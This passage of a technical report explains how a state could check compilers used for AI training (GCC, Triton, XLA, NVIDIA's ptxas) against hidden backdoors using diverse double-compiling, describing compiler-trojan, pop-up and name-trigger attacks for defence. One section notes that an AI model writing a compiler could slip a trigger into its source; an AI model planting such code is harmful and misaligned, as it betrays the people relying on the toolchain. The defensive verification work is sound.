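GCC was the hardest case. Aaron Hatcher, a colleague of Wheeler's, first tried to recreate the GCC that came with the Linux distribution Fedora, but he could not, even with help from a Red Hat engineer, because Fedora had not kept all the necessary information. Wheeler therefore built a new *c*_A from the source of GCC 3.0.4 and tested that, with version 11.0 of Intel's C++ compiler as *c*_T. He chose this old version of GCC partly because Intel's compiler stopped with errors on GCC 3.4.4, 4.0.4 and 4.1.2.

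Some obstacles were trivial once understood. GCC's binary contains the full path of its build directory, so both builds had to use the same path. The build scripts also used an outdated form of the Unix `tail` command, which newer systems interpret differently.

A mismatch caused by a library called libiberty took far longer to track down. The build tool skipped recompiling the library because the compiled copy was newer than its source, although GCC's documentation described each stage as recompiling everything with the compiler from the stage before. The finished compiler therefore contained a piece that an older compiler had produced. After Wheeler forced a rebuild of the library on both sides, all seven files of the C compiler matched, including the main program of about 6.2 megabytes.

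The libiberty problem was an accident, but an attacker could exploit a similar one. If object code from the old compiler isn't recompiled with the new one, any malicious code in it remains, and a successful build log will not show it.

The failure with Fedora is the more useful lesson for a government that buys software. Wheeler suggests that governments could require suppliers of compilers for critical systems to provide the source and complete build instructions, and to keep the source portable enough that a second compiler can build it. He also wishes he had had diffoscope, a tool from the reproducible-builds movement for examining how two files differ. The same movement has made distributions much better at recording how they build their software, so a government starting today should have an easier time than he did.

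### Later uses

Others have made only limited use of diverse double-compiling. Wheeler describes one real application, to the C compiler of GNU Mes, which is part of the chain from a small seed to GCC. Its developers compiled Mes on three Linux distributions, Guix, Nix and Debian, with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc. The resulting Mes C compiler was identical every time. Wheeler welcomes the result but notes that it adds only limited confidence, because three of the builds used GCC and the distributions shared many components. A corrupt ancestor of the three GCC binaries could have affected all three builds in the same way.

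For his 2023 master's thesis at KTH, Niklas Rosencrantz built a trusting-trust attack that could steal Bitcoin, though the theft was hypothetical, and applied DDC as the defence. Neither his work nor the Mes work checked a current GCC or Clang binary as a distribution ships it, which is the check a state would need.

### Choosing the trusted compiler

The best *c*_T shares no code with *c*_A. Wheeler adds that no version of *c*_A should ever have compiled it, even during its initial bootstrap, since a corrupt compiler could have inserted malicious code. Clang is the obvious candidate for checking GCC, and vice versa. They are separate programs by different developers, but someone may have built a particular Clang binary with GCC, or the reverse, so the verifier has to trace the history of the binary as well as its source.

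Using an old compiler helps, because an attacker in 1995 could hardly have written a trigger for a compiler that nobody had yet designed. The copy must actually date from that time, so Wheeler recommends using original media from protected storage and comparing several independently kept copies. But few very old compilers can handle the C++ in a modern GCC. For this kind of problem, Wheeler suggests combining several steps and treating the whole as *c*_T. For example, an old compiler could build a somewhat newer one, which then compiles *s*_P. The sequence should be short, because every tool in it needs to be trustworthy.

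Wheeler considers an older version of *c*_A a weak choice for *c*_T, because one corrupt ancestor could have infected both. This objection largely doesn't apply to an old GCC that the state has bootstrapped from a readable seed, because none of its ancestors is an unread binary. A state that has built such a GCC therefore already has a good *c*_T and can use DDC to check the compilers its suppliers deliver.

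The trusted compiler can also run on a different processor. Suppose that *s*_A describes a compiler that produces x86 code, and that *c*_T produces ARM code. Stage1 then runs on an ARM machine but still produces x86 code, because *s*_A specifies x86 output, and stage2 should match *c*_A as usual. An attack hidden in the firmware or operating system of the x86 machines could not interfere. Wheeler recommends this kind of diversity but did not demonstrate it, and lists a test on a different processor and a much older operating system as future work. Problems are likely in practice, for instance if the source depends on a particular byte order.

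A state could also write its own compiler. It would need to handle only one program, and it would be acceptable for it to take a week to run. A simple compiler with few optimisations is easier to inspect, and perhaps to prove correct. Wheeler points out that the owner could keep it secret. An attacker would then have to corrupt it without knowing it existed.

An easier measure works with any *c*_T. Before the first stage, the verifier can rename variables and functions in *s*_P and reorder statements whose order does not matter. These changes preserve the program's meaning, so stage1 behaves as before, but a trigger that matches particular lines of text, as Thompson's did, will probably not fire. The second stage uses the original *s*_A. Altering *s*_P this way is worth doing on every run, although it would not stop a trigger that matches the program's structure.

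### Compilers written by AI agents

Writing a compiler from scratch used to take a skilled team a long time, so few verifiers would have considered it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents wrote a C compiler. If agents can produce such compilers cheaply, a state could commission one for a single check, or several from different companies' models. It could wait until the supplier had delivered *c*_A, when the attacker could no longer adapt the attack to the new compilers.

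Such a compiler is less independent than it may seem, because the models behind these agents have probably read the source of GCC and Clang and may repeat design choices and mistakes from both. Knight and Leveson found that even programs written by different programmers from the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. Wheeler replies that this result matters much less for DDC, which uses only one fixed pair of inputs, *s*_P and *s*_A, and looks for deliberate attacks. Two compilers are extremely unlikely to contain the same self-copying attack by accident.

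That reply also addresses most of the worry about AI-written compilers. A model trained on GCC's published source would not have learned a payload that exists only in a binary. Ordinary bugs in the new compiler would mostly cause crashes or mismatches, which waste time but do not make a corrupt *c*_A pass.

The new compiler's binary is a more serious problem. Agents write the source code, but an existing compiler has to compile it. If that compiler descends from *c*_A, the new compiler is not independent of *c*_A. Planning for a compiler that did not yet exist would have been difficult for an attacker, but a trigger aimed at something more general, such as the routines that read and write files, might still work. The agents' compiler may also rely on an existing assembler or linker. A state that wanted to use Anthropic's compiler, or one like it, would need to find out what built it, which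 outside tools it calls, and whether it can compile the C++ in a modern GCC.

Somebody also has to read the AI-written compiler's source, because a model could have written a trigger into it, with or without an attacker's influence. A compiler that handles only what *s*_P needs would be shorter and easier to review. Using models from two or three unrelated developers would also help, though perhaps less than it appears to, since the models learned from much of the same code. An AI-written compiler is a good addition to a check that already uses Clang or a GCC bootstrapped from a seed, but it would be a poor choice as the only *c*_T until people have more experience with such compilers.

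### A match does not make the source honest

DDC shows that a binary matches its source, but the source may itself be malicious. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015, which after an update quietly added telemetry calls to the programs it compiled. DDC would not normally detect such a feature, because a compiler passes the test if the feature is in its source.

Wheeler answers that DDC makes reading the source worthwhile, because reviewers know that the compiler they run matches the source they read, and that it was never meant to replace that reading. This is fair, but the reading is a large job. Even the GCC 3.0.4 source, from 2002, was a compressed archive of more than 18 megabytes, although that covered several languages besides C. A state can reduce the work by leaving out languages it does not need and by reviewing only what has changed since a version it has already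 examined.

Attackers can also write malicious code that looks harmless, and programmers hold contests in doing this. Wheeler observes that simple measures defeat many of the published tricks. For example, automatically reformatting the source before anyone reads it removes misleading indentation. A skilled attacker would presumably use less familiar tricks.

The parent's source, *s*_P, deserves as much attention as *s*_A. Suppose an attacker adds a self-copying attack to the source of version 2 of a compiler and removes it from version 3. The supplier builds version 3 with version 2, so the binary of version 3 is corrupt even though its source is clean. If the verifier runs DDC on version 3 with version 2's source as *s*_P, the attack passes through stage1 into stage2, and stage2 matches the supplier's corrupt binary. Wheeler calls this a pop-up attack. A reviewer who compared only version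 1 with version 3 would miss it. The remedy is to review every version that served as a parent, or to run DDC on each release before using it to build anything.

### Tools that run after the compiler

Malka and colleagues raise a different objection, arguing that a second compiler does not help detect their attack because the corrupt `strip` alters both of the compared outputs in the same way.

This is correct if the verifier replaces only the compiler. Let *k* be the clean program that an honest compiler produces from *s*_A, and let *m* be the corrupt `strip`. The supplier's build and the verifier's build then give

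*c*_A = *m*(*k*)

stage2 = *m*(*k*)

and the test passes. Wheeler's own test on GCC had a weakness of this kind. He treated the assembler, the linker and the standard C library as outside the compiler and used one Fedora machine throughout. A corrupt assembler on that machine could have altered both results in the same way.

The method itself does not require this restriction, however. In the 2005 paper, Wheeler already proposed widening the definition of *c*_A until it includes every tool under suspicion, and widening *s*_A to match. Wheeler does not discuss `strip` by name, but it fits in easily:

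1. On an independent system, use *c*_T to compile the source of both the compiler and `strip`. Leave the results unstripped.
2. Use the new compiler to compile both sources again, and use the new `strip` on the results.
3. Compare the results with the supplier's compiler and the supplier's `strip`.

If *n* is the honest `strip` that the source describes, the comparison is now between

*c*_A = *m*(*k*)

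stage2 = *n*(*k*)

The files differ because *m* adds code that *n* does not. An honest supplier would also have used *n*, and the files would match. The first stage only has to produce a program that behaves as its source specifies, so the verifier does not need another `strip` that produces exactly the same bytes, just as *c*_T does not need to produce the same code as *c*_A.

Malka and colleagues are therefore right about DDC as people have usually run it, but wrong if they mean that the method cannot be extended to such tools. Their attack shows how much the extension has to cover, because any program that both sides share and that can write to the files during a build remains unchecked. This includes the C library, the shell and copying tools such as `cp`. The verifier needs the source of each tool in the widened *c*_A, and each tool has to build reproducibly. Wheeler lists extending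 the idea to an entire operating system as future work.

A more practical arrangement is to include the compiler, assembler, linker, `strip`, `patchelf` and C library in *c*_A, and run the independent side on a system whose remaining tools have a different origin. A system bootstrapped from a readable seed is better than a second copy of the same distribution, because the corrupt `strip` could not have reached it.

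## Extending the check to LLVM, Triton and XLA

Wheeler's 2005 paper covered only compilers that compile themselves, which would have ruled out Triton and XLA. His dissertation removed this limit by allowing the parent compiler to be a different program from the compiler under test. Triton's parent is the host compiler that built it, so diverse double-compiling (DDC) can test a Triton binary even though Triton does not compile itself.

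### The two stages for Triton

Suppose that a supplier built Triton with Clang. The compiler under test, *c*_A, is the supplier's Triton binary, including the copy of LLVM inside it. Write *s*_Triton for the source of both and *s*_Clang for the source of the parent. The trusted compiler *c*_T could be a GCC that the state has bootstrapped from a readable seed. The two stages are then

stage1 = *c*(*s*_Clang, *c*_T)

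stage2 = *c*(*s*_Triton, stage1)

and the verifier checks whether stage2 and *c*_A are identical. For XLA, the source of XLA and its LLVM takes the place of *s*_Triton. Triton itself never runs during the test, so it doesn't matter whether Triton gives the same output every time. Clang must do so, because it is the parent. Wheeler notes that a parent may still use several threads, whose timing varies from run to run, as long as the variation never reaches its output.

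A state that has already verified its Clang has finished the first stage and now needs only an ordinary reproducible build of Triton, with the supplier's version of Clang and the supplier's settings. If the state will use its own build, it can stop there, because it has no foreign binary to compare. The comparison matters when the state has to accept a ready-made package or judge whether another organisation used the Triton it said it used.

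Deciding what belongs to *s*_Triton is harder. Wheeler counts a library as part of the compiler if it runs during a stage, and as part of the source if the build only takes it as input. By this rule, the prebuilt LLVM libraries that Triton's build downloads are part of Triton's source, although nobody can read them. If the supplier and the verifier link the same libraries, any malicious code in them ends up in both binaries and the test still passes. LLVM writes the PTX, so it would be a good place for a payload.

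The verifier therefore has to compile LLVM from source in the second stage. The verifier also needs to know how the supplier built LLVM, because the supplier may have used a different compiler for it than for the rest of Triton. LLVM's build also compiles a program called TableGen and runs it to generate part of LLVM's C++ code. If the verifier uses a prebuilt TableGen to save time, the test relies on another unexamined binary.

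### A cheaper test on the PTX

Full DDC fails if the supplier did not record its build, as Hatcher and Wheeler found with Fedora's GCC. A cheaper test avoids this by comparing what two copies of Triton produce. The verifier builds Triton and LLVM with two unrelated host compilers, for example the bootstrapped GCC and a Clang that no GCC has ever compiled:

*T*₁ = *c*(*s*_Triton, GCC)

*T*₂ = *c*(*s*_Triton, Clang)

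The two binaries will differ. The verifier then gives both of them the same set *K* of GPU kernels and requires, for every kernel *k* in *K*,

*c*(*k*, *T*₁) = *c*(*k*, *T*₂)

where the outputs are PTX files and have to agree character for character.

DDC and the PTX test both rely on the principle that two accurate compilations of the same source produce programs that behave alike. DDC compares the programs' output on one input, the source of the compiler under test, and a match covers everything that compiler will ever do, whereas a match in the PTX test covers only the kernels tested. For those kernels, it means that neither host compiler has made Triton alter the PTX, unless both carry an attack with the same effect. The verifier can also include the supplier's binary as a third copy of Triton. This requires knowing which version of the source the binary came from, but not the supplier's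 build instructions.

This test is an inference from Wheeler's work, and nobody appears to have published a trial of it on Triton or XLA. It should need little equipment, because compilers can generate PTX on a CPU and Triton already has tests that run without a GPU.

### Why rounding does not excuse a mismatch

Engineers who work with GPUs are used to results that differ slightly between runs, so they might dismiss a failed comparison as normal variation. OpenXLA separates two causes of such differences. First, the compiler may choose different kernels from one compilation to the next, because it chooses by measuring their speed. Second, when the compiled program runs, thousands of GPU threads may add numbers to the same place in memory in whatever order they arrive. The order affects the rounding, so even an identical binary can give different numbers.

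The second cause cannot affect the PTX test, because the test never runs the kernels. A PTX file contains the instruction for each thread to add its number, and this text is the same whatever order the threads arrive in. The verifier can remove the first cause by fixing the choice of kernels beforehand. Both builds come from the same source and receive the same input, so they should then write the same text.

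Builds made with untampered compilers can also differ because C++ lets a compiler evaluate a function's arguments in any order. GCC and Clang often choose opposite orders, so if a line of Triton's source creates two instructions in the arguments of one function call, the two builds of Triton may write those instructions in opposite orders. The fix is to change the line so that it forces an order, much as Wheeler changed tcc, and to use the changed source for both builds.

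Rounding can also affect the compiler's output text in one narrow case, when the compiler calculates a constant in advance. LLVM does ordinary arithmetic on constants in its own software, which should behave the same under any host compiler, but it may use the host's math library for functions such as sine, and two libraries can differ in the last digit. Such a mismatch would be a single constant that differed in the same way every time, and a verifier could trace it to the library.

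Every mismatch should therefore have a traceable cause, and the verifier should keep looking until they find it. Comparing the intermediate forms narrows the search. If the Triton IR from both builds matches but the LLVM IR does not, the difference arose between those two stages.

### What the PTX test misses

The table shows how the two tests differ in what they cover, assuming that a verifier runs full DDC on the supplier's binary and uses the same binary as one of the copies in the PTX test.

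| Where the malicious code is | Full DDC | PTX test |
|---|---|---|
| In the supplier's Triton binary, altering a kernel in the set | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| In the supplier's Triton binary, altering only kernels outside the set | Mismatch | Match |
| In the supplier's Triton binary, acting on the host machine | Mismatch | Match |
| In ready-made LLVM libraries that every build links | Match | Match |
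| In the published source of Triton or LLVM | Match | Match |
| In `ptxas` or the GPU driver | Match | Match |

A payload that waits for a kernel outside the set is the main weakness. Random sampling does little about it. Suppose that the trigger fits one kernel in a thousand and the verifier tests a thousand kernels chosen at random. The chance that all of them miss the trigger is

(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

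An attacker can also make the trigger far rarer than that, for instance by aiming at a matrix multiplication of one particular size.

A better set is the one the training run will use. The state can run the first few steps of training, record every kernel that Triton compiles, and give them all to both builds. The record has to include the data types, block sizes, compiler options and type of GPU, since each of these changes the PTX. If the run later needs an unrecorded kernel, the software should stop until somebody has checked it.

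A payload might also detect the test and stay inactive, for example on a machine without GPUs or whenever a user saves the PTX to disk. Thompson's code did this when a user printed the compiler's intermediate text. Comparing saved copies would then prove little about what `ptxas` received in the real run. The state can avoid this by compiling the recorded kernels in advance, comparing the results, and having the training machines load only the files that passed, so that the compiler cannot behave differently later.

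### Ready-made binaries that enter the build

The downloaded LLVM would undermine the PTX test as well, and keeping it out of both builds takes more than choosing another host compiler.

The build script for Triton-Ascend, Huawei's version of Triton for its own AI chips, downloads LLVM as an archive and unpacks it without checking it against a known hash. The main Triton project's script may differ. Triton-Ascend's script stores the unpacked copy in the user's home directory with a note of the web address, and later builds reuse any copy whose note matches. A verifier's second build could therefore use the LLVM from the first. For NVIDIA's tools, the script runs whatever copy is already in place and reads the version number it prints, but a corrupt copy could print the same number.

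The same script selects Clang as the host compiler and LLVM's linker by default. Unless the verifier changes the compiler setting, a build meant for GCC will use Clang again. The script also turns on `ccache`, which the verifier has to disable here too. It treats compiler warnings as errors, so a warning that only GCC gives could stop the build.

Triton-Ascend has a setting, `TRITON_OFFLINE_BUILD`, that forbids the downloads and stops the build if the user has not supplied LLVM. Nixpkgs introduced this setting in its patch against the downloads. According to the script's comments, the project does not test the setting automatically, and nothing checks whether the supplied parts are compatible. A state should use it anyway, with the network disconnected and a new, empty home directory for each build.

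Triton requires an exact version of LLVM, often a development snapshot rather than a release that a distribution would carry. Nixpkgs compiles such a snapshot from source. The change that moved it from a June 2025 snapshot to one from July 2025 also added LLVM's linker, which Triton 3.5.0 and later need to build. A user called cheimes offers separate LLVM packages for Triton on Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 in *llvm-triton*, but these are unofficial and come without guarantees. Nixpkgs's recipe is the better starting point because a state can run it itself.

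Besides `ptxas`, NVIDIA's `libdevice.10.bc` needs attention. It is a library of mathematical functions for GPUs, in the binary form of LLVM IR. Triton comes with its own copy, according to *Compiling triton with .github/scripts/*, a forum thread from the time of PyTorch 2.0. When a kernel uses one of the library's functions, LLVM copies the function's code into the kernel, so it becomes part of the PTX. Both builds would copy the same code, so the comparison could not detect anything malicious in it. The file is easier to examine than `ptxas` because LLVM's own tools can turn it back into readable IR.

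The installed CUDA version can also affect the PTX. Each PTX file begins with a version number, and an earlier version of Triton could set this number higher than the available `ptxas` accepted. Nixpkgs fixed this by capping the number at 8.5, the highest that CUDA 12.6 supports. Both builds in a PTX test should therefore use the same CUDA version, or the first lines of their PTX files may differ for a harmless reason.

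### What XLA downloads

XLA's build system, Bazel, fetches NVIDIA's software in a more orderly way. OpenXLA's *Hermetic CUDA overview* says that Bazel downloads fixed versions of CUDA, cuDNN and NCCL (NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs) instead of using the copies installed on the machine. Two people who build the same version of XLA therefore start from the same NVIDIA files. Bazel can also take these files from a local directory, so a state can download them once, record their hashes and work from its own archive. OpenXLA has deprecated but not removed the older method, which uses the machine's installed CUDA.

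OpenXLA has since moved this guidance to a separate set of build rules. The page for these rules, google-ml-infra's *Hermetic Toolchains for ML*, states that every build "produces identical results regardless of the developer's machine environment." This is the project's own claim, and it covers both C++ and CUDA. Even if it is true, it does not replace DDC, because all the builds use the same tools. To apply either test to XLA, a verifier has to replace the C++ compiler in these rules with one of independent origin and keep every other input fixed.

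### Random identifiers, file order and paths

PyTorch writes the Triton code, so a state also has to match PyTorch's binary with its source, although PyTorch is not under test in the same way as Triton. Debian's changelog for its PyTorch package (2026) is the best recent record of what prevents this match. Until 30 May 2026, Debian compiled PyTorch with an option that puts debugging information in separate files. With this option, GCC generates a new random identifier for every file it compiles. The identifiers affected a label in each finished library, so three of PyTorch's libraries, including the main one for CPU work, differed between builds. Debian had used the option only to save memory during linking, and the maintainer removed it because Debian's current linkers do not need it.

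Two days later, Debian fixed a PyTorch script that collects small graphics programs for Vulkan, an interface to GPUs. The script had processed the programs in whatever order it found them, and the fix sorts them first. A compiler can have a similar fault if it loops over a table whose order depends on its entries' memory addresses. Running each build of Triton several times on the same kernel, before comparing the two builds, will usually expose the fault.

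Timestamps and paths are simpler to control. Many build tools support `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, a setting that replaces the current time with a fixed date. The debugging information in PTX can include the path of a kernel's Python source file, so both copies of Triton should read the kernels from the same path.

Building with a different host compiler can also fail. In May 2026, Debian (2026) had to add a missing line to PyTorch's source before GCC 14 or later would compile it. The mistake was ordinary and easy to fix, but a verifier who uses an unusual compiler should expect several like it.

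### Autotuning and caches

Autotuning causes the largest harmless differences, because the margin between two candidate kernels can be a few microseconds. OpenXLA lists thermal throttling, changes in clock speed and the scheduling of other programs among the things that can change which kernel is chosen. Two untampered builds may then use kernels with different block sizes, or one may use Triton where the other calls cuBLAS, so their PTX would have little in common.

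One remedy is to switch autotuning off with `--xla_gpu_autotune_level=0`, which makes XLA take a default or the first valid choice. The resulting kernels are usually slower. If the state leaves autotuning on for training, they also differ from the kernels it will use there, so the test would cover the wrong kernels.

A better option is for the state to run autotuning once on its own GPUs, save the results and load them into both builds. The setting `--xla_gpu_require_complete_aot_autotune_results` makes compilation fail if any choice is missing, which prevents XLA from measuring again without warning. OpenXLA's *Persisted autotuning (GPU only)* describes how to save the results as text, which a person can read and compare. The results depend on the type of GPU, and a new version of XLA may need new results.

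The saved file then needs protection like any other input. Someone who altered it could not add code to a kernel, but could make XLA use slow kernels or call NVIDIA's closed libraries instead of kernels the state had checked. The state should keep the file's hash with the compilers' hashes.

A separate setting, `--xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops`, makes the compiled program produce the same numbers on every run. OpenXLA warns that it can slow the program substantially, excludes some fast kernels, and stops compilation if an operation has no deterministic version. The setting is useful for checks that repeat part of a training run and compare the results, but the PTX test does not need it.

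Caches can cause the opposite problem, a meaningless match. Triton caches compiled kernels on disk to avoid recompiling them. If two copies of Triton shared this cache, the second could return a file that the first had written, and the verifier would be comparing the file with itself. XLA's cache of autotuning results has a related weakness, because OpenXLA relies on users to remove old entries and keep different versions of XLA apart. Each build should start with its own empty caches, except for any autotuning results that the verifier has loaded on purpose.

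### Code that appears only at run time

TorchInductor generates Triton code while a model is running, so no complete list of kernels exists before the run. A longer text or a larger batch may cause it to generate new ones. Recording the first steps of training will capture most kernels, but evaluation runs and the last, smaller batch can add others, so the recording should include those too.

TorchInductor also needs a host compiler on the training machine for its CPU code. A state that has verified its build machines could overlook this compiler, which may have come with the training machine's operating system. This compiler needs the same check as the host compiler that built PyTorch. If the state compiled everything in advance, it could remove all compilers from the training machines, but its researchers would lose some flexibility.

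### How much distributions build from source

Linux distributions have done part of this work. Debian's *pytorch* page lists version 2.12.1 in the testing and unstable editions, built for five families of processor, and 2.6.0 in the stable edition. The package is in Debian's main archive, which excludes CUDA, so it cannot contain the NVIDIA part of PyTorch. The fixes of May and June 2026 show that Debian is working to make the rest reproducible. The Reproducible Builds project builds Debian packages twice under varied conditions and publishes the differences. Its tests include PyTorch, so a state can follow the progress there.

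Debian's Triton is much less useful. In 2025, Debian still had Triton at version 2.0.0, and only in its unstable edition. Debian builds it with its own LLVM 14 packages, so the build needs no download. But a verifier who compiled this Triton with two host compilers would still link the same Debian build of LLVM into both copies, unless they also rebuilt LLVM with each compiler.

Nixpkgs is the most practical route for Triton because it compiles both Triton and the matching LLVM from source. The user has to select the right package, however, because Nixpkgs also has a prebuilt Triton, which it adapts by correcting the library paths and adding a link to `ptxas`. These changes give the file a different hash from the one the Triton project published, so a state that finds this package on a machine has to account for the difference. According to Nixpkgs, PyTorch and Triton each list the other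 as a dependency, so the packagers remove one of the two declarations to break the circle.

| Component | Source build available | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch for CPUs | Debian, version 2.12.1 | Debian fixed known differences between builds in mid-2026 |
| PyTorch for NVIDIA GPUs | Outside Debian's main archive | Depends on NVIDIA's closed compiler and libraries |
| LLVM for Triton | Nixpkgs, snapshot of July 2025 | Each new Triton may need a new snapshot |
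| Triton | Nixpkgs; Debian has only version 2.0.0 | `ptxas` and `libdevice` arrive ready-made |
| XLA | OpenXLA's own Bazel build | CUDA, cuDNN and NCCL arrive ready-made |

DDC requires both a source build and matching bytes. A brief search found no published bit-for-bit comparison of Triton or XLA from any distribution, and no current results for Guix's builds of PyTorch, Triton or XLA. Guix would suit this work because its seed is readable. For now, a state should assume it will be the first to attempt a byte comparison of Triton or XLA and will have to find the remaining causes of difference itself. It can run the PTX test before resolving them, because that test does not need Triton's own binary to be reproducible.

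### Google's closed TPU compiler

XLA is open source, but Google supplies the part that produces TPU machine code as a closed library, `libtpu`. Without the library's source, a state cannot carry out the second stage of DDC or build a second copy to compare with the first. The state also has no equivalent of PTX to read, because Google does not publish documentation for the instruction set that the compiler outputs.

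A state can still check the steps before the closed library, `libtpu`. It can build JAX's compiled parts with two host compilers and require both builds to produce identical StableHLO, the list of array operations that XLA receives. This would expose an attack that altered the model's graph early in compilation, as ImpNet did in TVM. An attacker inside `libtpu` could make the same change later and pass the test. As with `ptxas`, comparing the library's hash with other customers' hashes would expose only an attack that targeted that state alone.

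Wheeler suggests that suppliers who will not release their source give it to a third party whom both sides trust. That party could build the TPU compiler through an independent host compiler, compare the result with the `libtpu` that the state had received, and report whether they matched. It would also have to review the source, since the state could not. Nothing indicates that Google has offered this. If a supplier refuses to give its source to either the customer or a third party, Wheeler advises treating that supplier as a higher risk. Such a refusal might change little for a state that rents TPUs in Google's data centres, because the state already depends on Google for the chips and the machines around them.

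## Getting the source of the closed PTX assembler, replacing it or avoiding it

If NVIDIA released the source of `ptxas`, diverse double-compiling (DDC) could test it in the same two stages as Triton. The parent compiler appears to be GCC, whose source is public. With *c*_T as the trusted compiler, the stages would be

stage1 = *c*(*s*_GCC, *c*_T)

stage2 = *c*(*s*_ptxas, stage1)

and stage2 should be identical to the `ptxas` in the CUDA Toolkit. Outsiders could attempt the first stage today, but only NVIDIA has *s*_ptxas, so nobody else can run the second.

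Two independent assemblers produce different machine code from the same PTX even when neither has been tampered with, so comparing the output of `ptxas` with that of an unrelated assembler would not solve this problem. A state can therefore try to get the source, replace `ptxas` with another program, or buy hardware that has an open compiler.

### What `ptxas` contains

The fullest public description of `ptxas` is *PTXAS v13.0*, the front page of the unofficial study that found signs of GCC in the binary. It covers version 13.0.88, which NVIDIA built in August 2025. The study seems to be one person's work and relies on static analysis, which examines a program's file without running it. Because there was no published source to compare with, the analyst had to infer what most of the 40,185 functions in `ptxas` do. The sizes and counts are probably reliable, but the interpretations are less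 certain.

*Binary Layout*, another page of the study, divides the machine code of `ptxas` into three parts. A front end of 2.9 megabytes reads and checks the PTX, an optimiser of 5.8 megabytes improves the program and assigns its values to registers, and a back end of 17.6 megabytes produces the SASS. The back end is large mainly because it has thousands of nearly identical functions, each encoding one form of instruction. `ptxas` runs 159 optimisation phases between reading the PTX and encoding the result. An attacker could add another phase at many points in this sequence, and it would not be visible in the PTX.

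The study also found more than a thousand undocumented settings, whose names NVIDIA had disguised by shifting each letter 13 places through the alphabet. `ptxas` reads these settings from environment variables and configuration files, so someone with access to a build machine could change the machine code it produces without altering `ptxas` or the PTX. A state should run `ptxas` with an empty environment and record the exact command.

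*Embedded ptxas* reports that the linker's copy of the compiler contains about 6 kilobytes of code for injecting bugs on purpose. Compiler developers use such code to test whether their checks catch errors, so its presence is not suspicious. The study does not establish whether a user can switch it on in the released program. If so, someone could make an unmodified copy from NVIDIA generate wrong code, and comparing hashes would not detect it.

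### A kernel whose name changed its machine code

In 2025, developers working on Triton found that a kernel using 8-bit numbers ran about 100 teraflops faster (100 trillion more operations per second) when its name contained "cutlass". CUTLASS is NVIDIA's open-source library of templates for matrix multiplication.

dsl-learn's *CUDA black magic* gives a recipe for reproducing it. The recipe supplies two PTX files for the same attention kernel, differing only in the function's name, and runs both through `ptxas` 12.8.93 for a Blackwell data-centre chip. Anyone can then compare the two cubins, and no GPU is needed. Henry Zhu, who blogs as maknee, in *Maybe consider putting "cutlass" in your CUDA/Triton kernels* (2025), found the same effect in a matrix multiplication. The PTX instructions were identical, but the SASS was not:

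| | Ordinary name | Name containing "cutlass" |
|---|---|---|
| Registers per thread | 188 | 214 |
| Loads from shared memory | Grouped together | Spread among the arithmetic |
| Instruction that sets registers to zero | One for the tensor cores | One for ordinary arithmetic |

*Binary Layout* places "cutlass-aware scheduling heuristics" in the part of `ptxas` that orders instructions. maknee also found the word "cutlass" in the binary and overwrote it, which switched the behaviour off.

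The gain is usually much smaller than the original report suggests. maknee tested more than 15 projects on an RTX 3090 and several on an H100. One CUTLASS example ran 20% slower with the behaviour switched off. The speed of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, changed by about 1%, and that of Triton kernels on the RTX 3090 generally did not change. Some kernels ran faster without the behaviour. These tests did not include the Blackwell chip in dsl-learn's recipe, so they neither confirm nor refute the figure of 100 teraflops.

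The rule works like a trigger, since `ptxas` emits different machine code when it recognises a string in its input. Here the "payload" is an optimisation, and nothing points to malice. NVIDIA knows how its own library's kernels behave, so it may have judged that this scheduling suits them and would often slow down others. The projects that maknee compiled both ways passed their own checks on the results. But the way people found the rule should worry a state. They noticed it because the kernel ran much faster, and a rule that slightly changed the results of one named kernel would not have attracted the same attention.

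A state can defend against triggers that depend on names by giving every kernel a neutral name before passing it to `ptxas`, much as Wheeler suggested renaming variables before the first stage of DDC. Triton already lets a programmer set the name that appears in the PTX. The state can also compile each kernel under several random names and check that the resulting instructions are the same. Renamed kernels lose any speed that the CUTLASS rule would have provided. Renaming does not protect against triggers that depend on a pattern of instructions.

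The edited copy of `ptxas` also ran normally, so it evidently does not check its own integrity. Anyone who can write to the file can change what it does, which is a good reason to check its hash before every build, not only at installation.

### What NVIDIA would have to hand over

Governments have obtained confidential access to the source of other companies' products, but nothing indicates that NVIDIA has offered it for `ptxas`. If NVIDIA only let engineers read the source at its offices, they could look for malicious code but could not tell whether that source produced the `ptxas` on their own machines.

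For DDC, the state would need four things:

- **The complete source, including the files that generate other files.** The static analysis indicates that the standard tools Flex and Bison generated the code that reads PTX, and that templates generated the encoding functions. Reviewers should get the original grammar and templates, which are much shorter than the generated code, and the programs that process them.
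- **The source of every library inside the file.** According to *Methodology*, `ptxas` takes functions from only a few basic system libraries at run time. Any other library code it uses must be inside the binary, where it could cause a mismatch as libiberty did in Wheeler's test.
- **The exact build recipe.** This includes the compiler and linker options, the order of the files and the stripping of the finished program. The binary also contains a path from NVIDIA's build system and a build number, which the verifier would have to reproduce.
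- **The parent compiler.** NVIDIA would have to name the version of GCC, disclose any changes it had made, and supply the same header files and system libraries.

The state must also be able to build the program on a machine it controls, with its own trusted compiler. If every step had to run on NVIDIA's computers with NVIDIA's tools, the test would show little, because the same corruption could affect both sides of the comparison. Using the state's machine need not expose NVIDIA's secrets. It could sit in a locked room on NVIDIA's premises with no network connection, and the state's engineers could leave with only the hashes and a written result.

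NVIDIA should first show that it can rebuild its own released file. Like Fedora with its GCC, NVIDIA may not have kept the necessary records if it never expected such a request. It is better for a state to make the agreement before the release it intends to use, so that NVIDIA knows what to record.

Even after a match, reviewers would have to read the source. About two-thirds of the machine code is in the back end, and templates generated much of that, so reviewers could concentrate on the templates and the 159 phases. They might have to do this only once every few years, because version 13.0 supports every generation from Turing (2018) to Blackwell, and a state could keep using one reviewed version until it bought newer chips. The agreement should also cover the linker, the driver's compiler and `cicc`. The linker's copy of the assembler shares its source with `ptxas`, so reviewers would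 read that part only once, though each binary needs its own DDC run.

### Why a replacement must know the chip's timing

An assembler in the narrow sense turns each line of SASS text into the matching bits. `ptxas` also has to choose the SASS instructions and set how long the chip waits between them.

A CPU normally holds an instruction back until its inputs are ready. *Decoding CUDA Binary* (2019), by Hayes, Hua and colleagues, explains that NVIDIA moved much of this work from the chip to the compiler. Since the Kepler generation of 2012, the compiler has had to state the minimum number of cycles between instructions. Since Volta, every instruction has carried this information in its own bits. Suppose a multiplication takes four cycles and the next instruction adds to its result. If the compiler allows only three cycles, the addition uses the register's old value, and no error message appears.

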